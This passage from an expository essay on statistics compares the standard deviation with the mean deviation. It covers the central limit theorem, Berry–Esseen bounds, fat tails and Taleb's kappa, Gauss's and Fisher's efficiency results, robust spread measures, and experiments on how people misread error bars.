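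The result matters even to someone who prefers the mean deviation, because the mean deviation of a large total depends on the variances of its parts, not on their mean deviations. It is about 0.80 times √(nσ²). For example, one ±1 coin and the total of two such coins both have a mean deviation of 1, but their variances are 1 and 2. The total of a hundred single coins therefore has a mean deviation of 8.0, while the total of a hundred pairs has one of 11.3.

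This defence requires a finite variance and terms that are at least nearly independent. If the terms have different distributions, they must also satisfy Lindeberg's condition, which, according to *Independence in Mathematics*, ensures that no single term has too much influence. Even then, the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, but people use it for sums of thirty or a hundred terms.

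### The Berry–Esseen bound

Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen independently found a limit on the error for finite n in the early 1940s. Let β be the third absolute central moment in units of σ³, that is, β = E|X − μ|³/σ³. For every z, the probability that the standardised sum is at most z differs from Φ(z) by no more than

Cβ/√n

for a constant C that is the same for all distributions. Mathematicians have spent decades trying to find the smallest valid C. According to *The Berry–Esseen constant*, a list of the known bounds, the best upper bound fell from 0.82 in 1967 to 0.4690 in 2013. Esseen showed in 1956 that C cannot be below 0.4097. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, proved that 0.4097 is enough once n is extremely large, and their threshold is a number with about 43 quadrillion digits. Whether it is enough for every n is still an open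 question.

For a fair coin β = 1, so with a hundred coins the error is at most 0.047. The true error is almost as large, since the total is zero or less with probability 0.540 and the normal curve gives 0.500. The rate of 1/√n therefore cannot be improved in general. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.001 would take about 220,000 coins.

An error of 0.047 is tolerable for an event with probability 0.5, but the bound is useless for an event with probability 0.001, since it would allow the true figure to be anything from zero to almost 5%. Quantities with an infinite third moment, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, have no Berry–Esseen bound, although the central limit theorem applies to them.

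### The centre before the tails

The table gives the probability that a sum of a hundred independent terms exceeds its mean by at least a given number of standard deviations. The exponential distribution, which often describes waiting times, is lopsided but has fairly thin tails.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal approximation | Exponential terms | Student's t terms, three degrees of freedom |
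|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 6.7 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 370 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 4,400 |

The normal curve is accurate for both sums at one standard deviation, but it understates the probability by half at three. At five, it is wrong by a factor of about 20 for the sum of exponential terms and about 800 for the sum of t-distributed terms.

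Lopsidedness explains part of the error. *The Laws of Large Numbers*, a post on the cumulants that come after the variance, treats the third cumulant as the next correction to the central limit theorem. If γ is the third cumulant divided by σ³, the probability of exceeding z standard deviations rises by about

γ(z² − 1)φ(z)/(6√n)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The correction is zero at z = 1, which is why the exponential sum matches the normal curve so closely there. For exponential terms γ is 2, and at z = 3 the correction raises the estimate from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 400, close to the true figure. At z = 5 the corrected estimate is still four times too low.

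For the t distribution the cause is different, because a single extreme term can produce an extreme total. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, draws on the physicists Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Potters, who divide the distribution of such a sum into a normal centre and outer zones that keep the fat tails of the original terms. With n terms, the border between them moves outwards like √(n log n). The standard deviation of the sum grows like √n, so the border's distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations, grows only like √(log n). Going from a hundred terms to a million multiplies that distance by 1.7.

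### Thirty files on a 16 MB disk

Entropic Thoughts' *It Takes Long to Become Gaussian* tests the normal approximation on real data, using the example of copying 30 randomly chosen files from a documents folder to a medium that holds 16 MB. Files in the folder have a mean size of 160 kB and a standard deviation of 0.9 MB, so the expected total is about 4.8 MB, with a standard deviation of √30 × 0.9 ≈ 4.9 MB. With more precise figures, 16 MB is 2.38 standard deviations above the expected total, and the approximation gives a 0.8% chance that the files will not fit.

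The author then drew many random groups of 30 from the actual files. The total exceeded 16 MB in 4.8% of cases, six times the rate predicted by the normal curve, and some groups came to about 50 MB. Someone who copied 30 files every day would expect about three failures a year based on the normal curve but would get about 17. Cantelli's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, gives an upper limit of 15%.

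The folder holds 560 files, so any particular file appears in about 5% of groups, and one or two very large files could cause most of the overflows. The theorem still applies, since any fixed collection of files has a finite variance, but 30 terms are too few. The author found that the tails still fit poorly with 1,000 terms.

The other three examples show smaller errors. The probability that the S&P 500 share index falls more than 1,000 points over 30 days is 0.9% under the normal curve and 1.9% in the data. The probability that 30 Finnish lakes cover more than 7,000 km² is 0.4% under the curve and 1.4% in the data, and the probability that 30 armed conflicts kill more than 250,000 people a year is 2.5% under the curve and 4.8% in the data. The author chose all four examples for their suspected heavy tails, so they show that the approximation can be poor at n = 30 but not how often it is.

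### When the variance is infinite

If the tail exponent α is below 2, the variance is infinite and scaling by √n no longer works. The normal distribution is then replaced as the limit by other members of a family called the stable laws. The sum of n independent copies of a stable quantity is distributed like one copy that has been shifted and stretched by a factor of n^(1/α). The normal distribution is the stable law with α = 2. It is the only one with a finite variance, because variances add, so a finite variance forces the stretch to be √n.

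Sums of independent quantities from one distribution with a tail exponent between 1 and 2 approach a stable law with the same α (given a suitable balance between the two tails). The typical size of the sum's deviation grows like n^(1/α), so the error of the average shrinks like

n^(1/α)/n = n^(1/α − 1)

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data, which is four times for α = 2, eight times for α = 1.5, 32 times for α = 1.25 and about 400 times for α = 1.13. Taleb associates exponents near 1.13 with the "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth. The Pareto distribution, for which P(X > x) = 1/x^α when x is at least 1, fits that rule at α = 1.16, where halving the error takes about 150 times the data. At α = 1, the case of Cauchy's curve, the average of a million observations is as widely scattered as a single observation.

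In this setting, the power α takes the place of the square. For independent, symmetric stable quantities with the same α, the mean deviations raised to the power α add. If α is 1.5, mean deviations of 3 and 4 combine to about 5.6, compared with 5 in the normal case. The mean deviation is still finite here, but using it to measure the error does not make the average converge any faster. Other estimators of the mean can do better than the plain average.

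### Taleb's κ

The exponent α describes the behaviour of very long sums. Taleb wanted a measure for the sums that people actually compute, and proposed κ (kappa). Let M(n) be the mean deviation of a sum of n independent copies of X. Then κ is the number for which

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ)), or κ = 2 − log n / log(M(n)/M(1))

For the normal distribution, M(n) grows like √n, so κ = 0. For a stable law, it grows like n^(1/α), so κ = 2 − α, which rises towards 1 as α falls towards 1. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the mean deviation of a sum of two draws is exactly 1.5 times that of one, so κ = 2 − log 2/log 1.5 ≈ 0.29.

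| Distribution | κ for 2 terms | κ for 30 terms | κ for 100 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Pareto, α = 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The t distribution and the Pareto distribution with α = 3 have the same tail exponent, but their κ values differ widely because the Pareto distribution has only one tail and no bell-shaped centre. Neither the tail exponent nor the finiteness of the variance shows this difference. Taleb puts κ at about 0.2 for the S&P 500 and between 0.3 and 0.7 for single shares, and concludes that investors need to diversify more than standard portfolio theory recommends.

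Taleb regards any κ above 0.15 as a sign that the normal approximation is unreliable. This rule can mislead for the t distribution, whose κ falls only like 1/log n. Taleb concludes that even a sum of a million terms does not behave like a normal quantity, which is correct in the far tails. But κ compares the sum with a single term, so that term's departure from normality keeps κ high even after the sum has become close to normal in shape. At a hundred terms, κ is still 0.16, although the ratio of the sum's mean deviation to its standard deviation is already 0.78, compared with 0.80 for a normal quantity.

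The sample sizes that Taleb derives from κ are also too large. He asks how many observations would make an average as precise, in mean deviation, as the average of 30 normal observations, when single observations have the same mean deviation. His answer is 120 for the t distribution and 543 for the Pareto distribution with α = 3, and more than a billion for the "80/20" case, with α about 1.14.

These figures come from a shortcut, n = 30^(1/(1 − κ)), which does not follow from the definition of κ. Under that definition, the average of n observations has mean deviation M(1)·n^(1/(2 − κ) − 1), and setting this equal to M(1)/√30 gives

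n = 30^((2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ))

The shortcut leaves a factor of (2 − κ)/2 out of the exponent. It also uses the κ calculated for sums of two terms, which is too high for longer sums. Taleb's exact formula for M(n) gives 44 observations for the t distribution, and the correct calculation gives about 60 for the Pareto distribution and about 1.6 million for the 80/20 case. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives 10¹¹ for the 80/20 case, in a comparison of stable laws matched by a scale parameter instead of by mean deviation, so the fat-tailed quantity starts with a much larger error.

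With the corrected figures, the boundary between finite and infinite variance matters more than Taleb allows. For the t distribution, the sample never needs to be more than π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as large as for the normal distribution, however precise the average has to be. For the Pareto distribution with α = 3, the ratio approaches 2.4. Where the variance is infinite, the ratio has no upper limit, and for α = 1.14 it already exceeds 50,000 when the normal sample is 30.

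## Estimating spread from data: standard deviation against mean deviation

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed a known distribution. In practice people estimate spread from a sample, and the sample's standard deviation and mean deviation both differ from the true values by amounts that vary from sample to sample. If one varies less, it needs fewer observations to reach the same precision. Gauss calculated the difference for normal errors in 1816, and his result is still the usual technical reason for preferring the standard deviation.

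### Gauss's comparison of six powers

Suppose that n errors come from a normal distribution centred on zero. As n grows, the average of their absolute values settles at 0.80σ, the average of their squares at σ² and the average of their cubes, ignoring signs, at 1.60σ³. Dividing by the constant and taking the matching root turns each average into an estimate of σ. If Kₚ is the absolute moment of order p, the estimate from p-th powers has, in large samples, a variance of

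(σ²/(np²)) · (K₂ₚ/Kₚ² − 1)

The bracket measures how unequal the p-th powers are. The division by p² comes from taking the p-th root, which divides a small percentage error by p.

Gauss calculated how many observations each method needs to match 100 observations used through their squares.

| Method | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Absolute values | 114 |
| Squares | 100 |
| Cubes | 109 |
| Fourth powers | 133 |
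| Fifth powers | 178 |
| Sixth powers | 251 |
| Median absolute deviation | 249 (should be 272) |

With high powers, the few largest errors determine the estimate, while with absolute values, large errors count for too little if the distribution is normal. The last figure in Gauss's list is a mistake, since his formula for the median method gives 272, the number David prints.

Gauss showed that squares gave the most precise estimate, but he recommended absolute values for ordinary work because they were easier to calculate with and only slightly less precise. He advised using them unless the sum of squares was already available or wanted for some other purpose. Bessel had apparently used absolute values for the 48 observations of the Pole Star. His "probable error", the size that half of all errors exceed, was 1.067 seconds. Gauss got 1.065 from absolute values, 1.024 from squares, 1.001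 from cubes and 1.045 from the median. The estimate from squares was itself uncertain by about 0.07, so 48 observations were too few to tell the methods apart.

### An efficiency of 88%

The figure of 114 takes only a few lines to derive. Each absolute error has mean σ√(2/π) and mean square σ², so its variance is σ²(1 − 2/π). To estimate σ, we multiply the average absolute error by √(π/2), which multiplies its variance by π/2. The variance of the estimate is therefore

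(π/2)(1 − 2/π)σ²/n = (π − 2)σ²/(2n)

If the errors are normal with mean zero, each squared error has mean σ² and variance 3σ⁴ − σ⁴ = 2σ⁴. The average of n independent squares therefore has variance 2σ⁴/n, which is 2/n when divided by the square of its mean. For large n, taking the square root about halves the percentage error, which cuts this ratio to a quarter, or 1/(2n). The estimate of σ therefore has a variance of about σ²/(2n).

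For normal data, the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation is the ratio of the variances of the two estimates of σ, 1/(π − 2) ≈ 0.88. The inverse, π − 2 ≈ 1.14, is the source of Gauss's figure that the mean deviation needs 114 observations to match the precision of the standard deviation with 100. At the same sample size, the estimate from the mean deviation has a variance about 14% larger, but its typical error is larger by only √1.14, or about 7%.

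These are large-sample figures, and the gap is smaller in small samples. *Deviation Deep Dive* (2025), a blog post that checks the theory by simulation, reproduces an exact formula for the mean deviation in normal samples of any size. The formula implies that the mean deviation has an efficiency of 0.91 for ten observations and 0.95 for five. With two observations, the two measures are equally efficient because each is a fixed multiple of the distance between the observations.

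### Eddington, Fisher and sufficiency

In *Stellar Movements* (1914), the British astronomer Arthur Eddington advised readers to estimate the error of a series of observations from the average residual, ignoring sign, rather than from the mean square. In a note he admitted that most textbooks advised the opposite, but said that his own advice "can be shown to be true".

When errors are normal and the sample is large, squared deviations give a better estimate of σ than the mean deviation or any other power. Fisher (1920) showed this in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation* by comparing σ₁, the estimate from the mean deviation, with σ₂, the estimate from squares, and then with estimates from every other power. According to Stigler (2005), in *Fisher in 1921*, Fisher did not know that Gauss had done this work a century earlier.

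To study small samples, Fisher worked out the exact distributions for four observations. He found that once σ₂ is known, neither σ₁ nor anything else in the sample gives further information about σ. He later called this property sufficiency.

The reason lies in the formula for the normal curve. The probability density of a sample of n values depends on the data only through

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

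so two samples with the same mean and the same sum of squared deviations are equally probable, whatever σ is. Take the samples −1, −1, 1, 1 and −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41. Both have mean 0 and a sum of squares of 4, so σ₂ is 1 for both. Their mean deviations are 1 and 0.71, which give values of σ₁ of 1.25 and 0.89. But if the data are normal, no value of σ makes one sample more probable than the other. The difference between 1.25 and 0.89 is therefore pure noise, and anyone who uses σ₁ adds that noise to the estimate.

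The reverse is not true, because someone who knows the mean deviation can still learn about σ from the squares. The samples −1, −1, 1, 1 and −2, 0, 0, 2 have the same mean deviation, but their sums of squares are 4 and 8. The first sample is 7.4 times as probable as the second if σ is 1, but only 1.6 times as probable if σ is 2.

Fisher went on to prove that a sufficient estimate is also the most precise one in large samples. There, σ₁ and σ₂ both vary normally around σ, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and a correlation r. For a given value of σ₂, the average value of σ₁ is

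σ + r(SE₁/SE₂)(σ₂ − σ)

Suppose s₂ is the standard deviation of a large sample from a normal distribution, and s₁ is another estimate of σ from the same sample, such as the mean deviation scaled to estimate σ. Their standard errors are SE₂ and SE₁, and their correlation is r. Given s₂, the expected value of s₁ is σ + r(SE₁/SE₂)(s₂ − σ). Because s₂ is sufficient, this expected value cannot depend on σ, so r(SE₁/SE₂) must equal 1, and SE₂ = r·SE₁. A correlation is never more than 1, so SE₂ is never larger than SE₁. For the mean deviation, r is 0.94, and its square is the efficiency of 0.88.

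Stigler thinks that this result mattered to Fisher for another reason. In 1916 Karl Pearson declined to publish a note by Fisher and asked for a logical defence of the method now called maximum likelihood, which chooses the value of σ that makes the observed data most probable. Fisher had none. For normal data the method leads to σ₂, and sufficiency was a defence Pearson could hardly dismiss. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), Fisher built a general theory of estimation on sufficiency, with σ₁ and σ₂ as the opening example, and defined efficiency as the proportion of the relevant information in the data that a statistic uses. Many people who did calculations preferred the mean deviation, and Fisher replied that taking 14% more observations is seldom less work than using the better formula.

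Sufficiency also explains why a scheme that David describes failed. In 1869 W. Jordan, a professor at Carlsruhe, proposed estimating spread from the n(n − 1)/2 differences between pairs of observations. He reasoned that so many numbers must give a much more precise estimate than n numbers could. The Danish official C. G. von Andrae objected that the differences are not independent, and that the average of their squares is twice the usual sample variance. Rearranging the data in this way therefore adds no information about spread beyond what the sample variance already gives.

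But the average absolute difference between observations, which von Andrae studied next, has an efficiency of 97.8% for normal data. It is twice the second L-moment of the sample, and people often call it Gini's mean difference, after the Italian statistician who reintroduced it in 1912. Measuring absolute distances between observations, rather than from their mean, recovers most of the mean deviation's 12% loss, so that loss does not come from using absolute values as such.

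### When the data are not normal

Sufficiency of the standard deviation depends on the normal curve. Fisher noticed in 1920 that if errors follow the double exponential (Laplace) curve, σ₁ comes close to having the same privileged position. For a general distribution, σ₁ and σ₂ settle at different values, so a fair comparison has to measure each statistic's error in proportion to its own target. If d is the mean deviation of the distribution and q is its fourth central moment divided by σ⁴, the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation is

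[(q − 1)/4] / [σ²/d² − 1]

| Distribution | Efficiency of the mean deviation |
|---|---|
| Flat | 0.60 |
| Triangular | 0.70 |
| Normal | 0.88 |
| Laplace | 1.25 |
| Student's t, five degrees of freedom | 2.35 |

The standard deviation estimates spread more precisely than the mean deviation when the tails are short and less precisely when they are long, because its precision depends on the fourth moment. When the fourth moment is infinite, as it is for Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the error of the sample standard deviation shrinks more slowly than 1/√n and the usual standard error formula no longer applies.

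Real data need not be as far from normal as these examples to reverse the ranking. The American statistician John Tukey showed this in a 1960 survey of "contaminated" distributions, in which most observations come from one normal distribution and a small fraction e from another with the same mean and three times the standard deviation. In units of the smaller standard deviation, the mean deviation of the mixture is √(2/π)(1 + 2e), its variance is 1 + 8e, and its fourth moment is 3(1 + 80e). Substituting these into the general formula gives

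{[3(1 + 80e)/(1 + 8e)² − 1]/4} / {π(1 + 8e)/[2(1 + 2e)²] − 1}

The table also gives the corresponding efficiencies of the mean difference and the median absolute deviation, all relative to the standard deviation.

| Share from the wider distribution | Mean deviation | Mean difference | Median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.2% | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 1.44 | 1.47 | 0.66 |
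| 5% | 2.03 | 1.79 | 1.20 |

The mean deviation becomes more efficient than the standard deviation when about 0.18% of the observations, or one in 570, come from the wider distribution. This agrees with the 0.2% that *Deviation Deep Dive* reports from the Swiss statistician Peter Huber's book *Robust Statistics* (1981). David puts the threshold at 0.8%, but at that level the formula already gives the mean deviation a relative efficiency of 1.35.

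Nobody could detect a disturbance this small in an ordinary sample. Among 1,000 normal observations, we expect 2.7 to lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 0.2% come from the wider distribution, we expect 3.3. So a researcher cannot conclude that the standard deviation is the more precise choice just because the data look normal.

The effect is so strong because the precision of the sample variance depends on the fourth moment. An observation from the wider distribution contributes on average three times as much as an ordinary one to the mean deviation, nine times as much to the variance and 81 times as much to the fourth moment. If one observation in a hundred comes from the wider distribution, the fourth moment rises by 80%, and the sample variance depends heavily on how many such observations happen to be in the sample.

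Taleb makes the same point about jumps in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. He simulates a normal quantity that switches to a larger variance 1% of the time, and concludes that outliers of five standard deviations make the mean deviation five times as efficient as the standard deviation. A calculation like Tukey's gives about four if the wider distribution has five times the standard deviation. The standard deviation is still more efficient when the jumps are milder. If the variance triples 1% of the time, for example, the mean deviation is 0.91 times as efficient.

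### Gorard's case for the mean deviation

The education researcher Stephen Gorard, in *Introducing the mean absolute deviation 'effect' size*, argues that social scientists should adopt the mean deviation. The main reasons are that newcomers can understand it as an average distance, and that squaring exaggerates extreme scores, which tempts analysts to delete them. Gorard also argues that the argument from efficiency applies only to random samples from a larger population. Many social scientists have the whole population or a non-random sample and want to describe those cases, so they have nothing to estimate and efficiency is irrelevant.

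This last point is sound. Fisher's result says nothing about which number is the better description of a class of thirty pupils.

Gorard is less convincing on estimation itself. For normal data, the population's mean deviation is 0.80σ, and the best large-sample estimate of it is 0.80 times the sample standard deviation. The sample's own mean deviation needs 14% more observations to do as well. Gorard is therefore wrong to call Fisher's argument circular on the grounds that each statistic is naturally the better estimate of its own population value. The mean deviation is also not sufficient for normal data, as the samples of four values show, although Gorard calls both statistics sufficient.

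In a simulation by Gorard, the standard deviation is clearly more precise than the mean deviation for a flat distribution, although the unscaled results seem to show that the mean deviation is slightly more efficient. The simulation draws 1,000 samples of ten whole numbers between 0 and 19, a population with a standard deviation of 5.77 and a mean deviation of 5. The sample standard deviations vary with a standard deviation of 1.025, and the sample mean deviations with one of 1.020. Because the two measures are on different scales, these errors should be compared as proportions of the population values, which are 17.8% for the standard deviation and 20.4% for the mean deviation. Unscaled errors would favour the mean deviation for normal data too, because it is the smaller number.

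The claim that the mean deviation is more efficient whenever data contain small errors is also too broad. If every measurement has a small independent normal error, normal data stay normal and the standard deviation remains more efficient. Tukey's result requires occasional errors much larger than the rest.

Gorard's larger simulation concerns effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by a measure of spread, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. Gorard generated 1,656 trials, each with 100 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 that stood for scores before and after a treatment. Across the trials, the correlation between the standard deviation and mean deviation of the gains was 0.953, and the correlation between the effect sizes calculated from them was 1.000 to three decimal places.

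Gorard concludes that the choice of measure makes no difference to the findings, and recommends the simpler one. That is reasonable for trials like these. The two effect sizes have the same numerator, and in theory their denominators vary by only 6 or 7% from trial to trial, while the average gain can be positive or negative. But the simulation cannot show that the mean deviation copes better with extreme scores, because all its scores lie between 0 and 1 and none are extreme. For the triangular distribution that the gains follow, the mean deviation has an efficiency of 0.70 relative to the standard deviation.

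### Two different targets

*Deviation Deep Dive* also simulates samples of 30 in which one value comes from a distribution three times as wide as the others. Both estimates of σ are too high, and σ₂, the one from squares, is further off. In large samples with the same share of values from the wider distribution, σ₂ would converge to 12.5% above the standard deviation of the ordinary observations, and σ₁ to 6.7% above it.

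Whether this counts against the standard deviation depends on what one wants to estimate. If the odd value is a recording error, the target is the spread of the other 29 values, and the mean deviation is closer. If it is a genuine observation, the target may be the standard deviation of the whole mixture, in which case σ₂ is right and σ₁ is too low. *Robust statistics*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists both misplaced decimal points and exceptional phenomena as causes of outliers.

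The difference matters for anyone who needs variances, for example to find the spread of a total. With 5% of observations from the wider distribution, the standard deviation of the mixture is 1.18 times that of the ordinary observations, but the mean deviation multiplied by 1.25 gives only 1.10. That is 7% too low, and more data does not remove the error, because the factor of 1.25 is correct only for normal distributions. The sample standard deviation is noisier but converges to the right value. In samples of more than about 190 observations, it is closer on average to the mixture's standard deviation than the scaled mean deviation is, even though the table lists the mean deviation as twice as efficient.

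For someone who needs the mean deviation itself, such as the buyer whose loss is proportional to the error, multiplying the standard deviation by 0.80 gives an answer that is 7.6% too high here. The sample mean deviation is correct in the long run and more precise. An efficiency above 1 therefore helps people who need the mean deviation, but it helps those who need the variance only if they know the distribution's shape well enough to convert one into the other.

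### Measures that resist outliers

The mean deviation is less sensitive than the standard deviation to extreme values, but it is not robust. If 99 values are 0 and one is M, the standard deviation is about 0.1M and the mean deviation about 0.02M, and both grow without limit as M grows.

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of a sample that, if corrupted, can make the estimate arbitrarily extreme. A single bad observation can do this to the standard deviation, the mean deviation or the mean difference, so in large samples their breakdown points are effectively zero.

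Robust methods are designed to describe the majority of the data. Rousseeuw (2019), in the lecture slides *Robust Statistics, Part 1*, states the goal as finding a result close to the one we would have found without the outliers. We can then identify the outliers by their distance from that result, which is difficult with the standard deviation because the outliers inflate it.

The median absolute deviation has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest that a sensible measure of spread can have, since beyond that most of the observations are bad. The interquartile range, the distance between the values that cut off the bottom and top quarters of the sample, has a breakdown point of 25%. For normal data, multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1.48 or dividing the interquartile range by 1.35 gives an estimate of σ.

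For normal data, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation are both only 37% as efficient as the standard deviation, so a researcher who uses either needs 272 observations to match the precision of the standard deviation with 100. Karl Pearson showed in 1920 that quantiles further from the median give a more efficient estimate. The distance between the values that cut off the bottom and top fourteenths of the data has an efficiency of 65%, but its breakdown point is only about 7%.

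In 1993, Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two measures that keep the 50% breakdown point and use the data more efficiently. To calculate Sₙ, one finds each observation's median distance from the others and multiplies the median of these distances by 1.19. To calculate Qₙ, one lists the distances between all pairs of observations in increasing order and multiplies the value about a quarter of the way up by 2.22. Neither uses distances from a central value, so neither assumes that the distribution is symmetric.

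| Measure | Efficiency for normal data | Breakdown point in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 100% | 0 |
| Mean difference | 98% | 0 |
| Mean deviation | 88% | 0 |
| Qₙ | 82% | 50% |
| Sₙ | 58% | 50% |
| Interquartile range | 37% | 25% |
| Median absolute deviation | 37% | 50% |

Qₙ weakens the case for using the mean deviation to guard against bad data. Qₙ is only six percentage points less efficient than the mean deviation, and it can withstand nearly half the sample being wrong. The case for the mean deviation as a simple description still holds, because few readers could say what Qₙ means.

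Resistance to outliers is useful only if the outliers do not matter. In Taleb's set of a million observations, the interquartile range, the median absolute deviation, Sₙ and Qₙ are all zero. If the one large value is a typing error, zero is the correct spread of the rest, but if it is a real gain, zero is badly misleading.

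## How people read a standard deviation

A precise estimate of spread is of little use to readers who misinterpret it. Taleb thinks people constantly mistake the standard deviation for the mean deviation, and much of the 2014 essay blames the name. Taleb attributes the confusion to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. An average distance is easier to picture than the square root of an average squared distance.

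Taleb writes that every newspaper that has tried to explain market volatility has described the mean deviation in words and then printed the standard deviation. He recalls the same mistake in documents from the US Department of Commerce and the Federal Reserve. He also claims that people who are given a standard deviation always make decisions as if it were the mean deviation. His essay includes no examples of the articles or documents, and no data on decisions. He proposes leaving the term "standard deviation" to mathematicians, physicists and statisticians who derive limit theorems, and giving everyone else the mean deviation.

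How much the mistake matters depends on the distribution. If daily returns on a share are normal with a standard deviation of 1.25%, the average move is about 1%, so someone who confuses the two overestimates the average move by a quarter. Salazar (2020), in *Standard Deviation and Fat Tails*, summarises Taleb's later view that the confusion is harmless when tails are thin and unforgivable when they are fat. In Taleb's set of a million observations with one huge value, a reader who takes the standard deviation of 1,000 for the average distance from the mean overestimates that distance by a factor of 500.

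### A question for 87 people in finance

The main evidence comes from a survey Taleb and Goldstein published in 2007. Decision Science News' *We don't quite know what we are talking about* (2007) reproduces the question. In it, a stock has an average return of 0% and "moves on average 1% a day in absolute value". Upward and downward moves are the same size on average, but single moves vary (for example, 0.6% or 1.45%). Returns follow a normal distribution, and a year has 256 business days. Respondents had to give the daily and yearly "sigma", defined in the question as the standard deviation of returns.

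The correct daily standard deviation is 1% × √(π/2), or about 1.25%. Over 256 independent days the variances add, so the yearly figure is √256 = 16 times as large, or about 20%. The usual answers were 1% and 16%. LeCompte's *Misunderestimating Volatility?* reports that only 3 of the 87 portfolio managers, traders, quantitative analysts and graduate students of financial engineering were right, and that underestimates outnumbered overestimates by 6.5 to 1.

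Respondents who answered 16% knew to multiply by the square root of the number of days, but they started from the daily mean deviation. Their result is the correct mean deviation for the year, which they reported as the standard deviation.

The error in the essay, taking a standard deviation for a mean deviation, leads a reader to overestimate everyday moves. The survey respondents made the reverse error, which makes large moves look too rare. With a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of 3% or more should happen about once in three years, but with the correct 1.25% it should happen about twice a year.

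LeCompte also reports that the same reasoning would understate the standard deviation of some fat-tailed returns by 90%, which would require the standard deviation to be ten times the mean deviation. At the ratio of 1.6 that Taleb gives for models with changing volatility, the understatement is 38%.

Trained people clearly do use an average absolute move as a standard deviation when a question prompts them to, but the survey doesn't show why. Some respondents may have known that the standard deviation is larger, but not by how much, and given the only figure they had. Others may have pictured a stock that moves up or down by exactly 1%, for which the standard deviation is 1%, although the question rules this out. Respondents saw one question in one wording, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a different name would have produced better answers. The question also uses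 "sigma", so the everyday meaning of "standard" may have had little effect on the result.

The survey also did not ask anyone to make a decision. To test the essay's claim, researchers would have to give some people the standard deviation of an investment and others its mean deviation, then compare their decisions. Goldstein later helped run experiments of this kind comparing the standard deviation with the standard error.

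### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation of an average, σ/√n, so unlike σ it shrinks as the sample grows. For a sample of 100, σ is ten times the standard error, so confusing the two can be much worse than mistaking σ for the mean deviation, the error that worries Taleb. For normal data, σ is about 1.25 times the mean deviation.

Charts encourage readers to confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, because an error bar, the thin line above and below an average, can stand for either. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles in *Nature Methods* from 2012. The bars stood for standard errors in 49% of cases and standard deviations in 42%, and in 5% the articles did not specify.

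Researchers find these bars hard to read too. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to move two averages apart on a website until they were just significantly different, meaning that a gap so large would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no true difference. The 473 respondents often had severe misconceptions and did not adequately distinguish standard error bars from 95% confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors each way in large samples.

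The right position depends on the type of bar. The difference between two independent averages with equal standard errors has a standard error √2 times as large, so the averages must be 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors apart to differ significantly at the 5% level. At that distance, bars of one standard error have a gap of 0.77 standard errors between them, while 95% confidence intervals overlap by 1.15 standard errors. If the bars show one standard deviation and each group has 100 members, they overlap along 86% of their length. The respondents also tended to overlook whether the averages came from separate groups or from the same people measured twice. If the two averages have a correlation of 0.5, a separation of 1.96 standard errors is enough, although the bars look the same.

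### Boulders on ice

Hofman and colleagues measured how such a chart affects a decision. They asked people recruited online to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder further across the ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, against 100 for the standard one. The standard deviation is 15.3 metres for both, so the special boulder beats the standard one only 57% of the time. Renting it raises the chance of winning by 7 percentage points, which is worth 17.5 Ice Dollars.

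All participants saw the averages from the same 1,000 simulated slides of each boulder. For some, the bars extended 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. For others, they extended 1.96 standard deviations, which made them about 32 times as long. Of 2,351 participants, 1,743 passed an attention check. Those who saw standard error bars thought on average that they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw standard deviation bars expected to win 67% of the time and offered 50. When captions described both intervals, the offers were 72 and 54 respectively, so a correct written explanation removed less than half of the difference.

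A second experiment, with 1,830 people after the same check, added two displays. One kept the short bars but stretched the axis to cover the range of single slides. The other was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder. Participants also put 100 balls into bins to show where they expected 100 slides to end. The table gives the results for the same small advantage.

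| Display | Average offer, Ice Dollars | Standard deviation of the expected slides, metres |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error bars | 88 | about 11 |
| Standard error bars, wider axis | 70 | about 11 |
| Standard deviation bars | 52 | about 17.5 |
| Animation of single slides | 49 | about 17.5 |
| Correct value | 17.5 | 15.3 |

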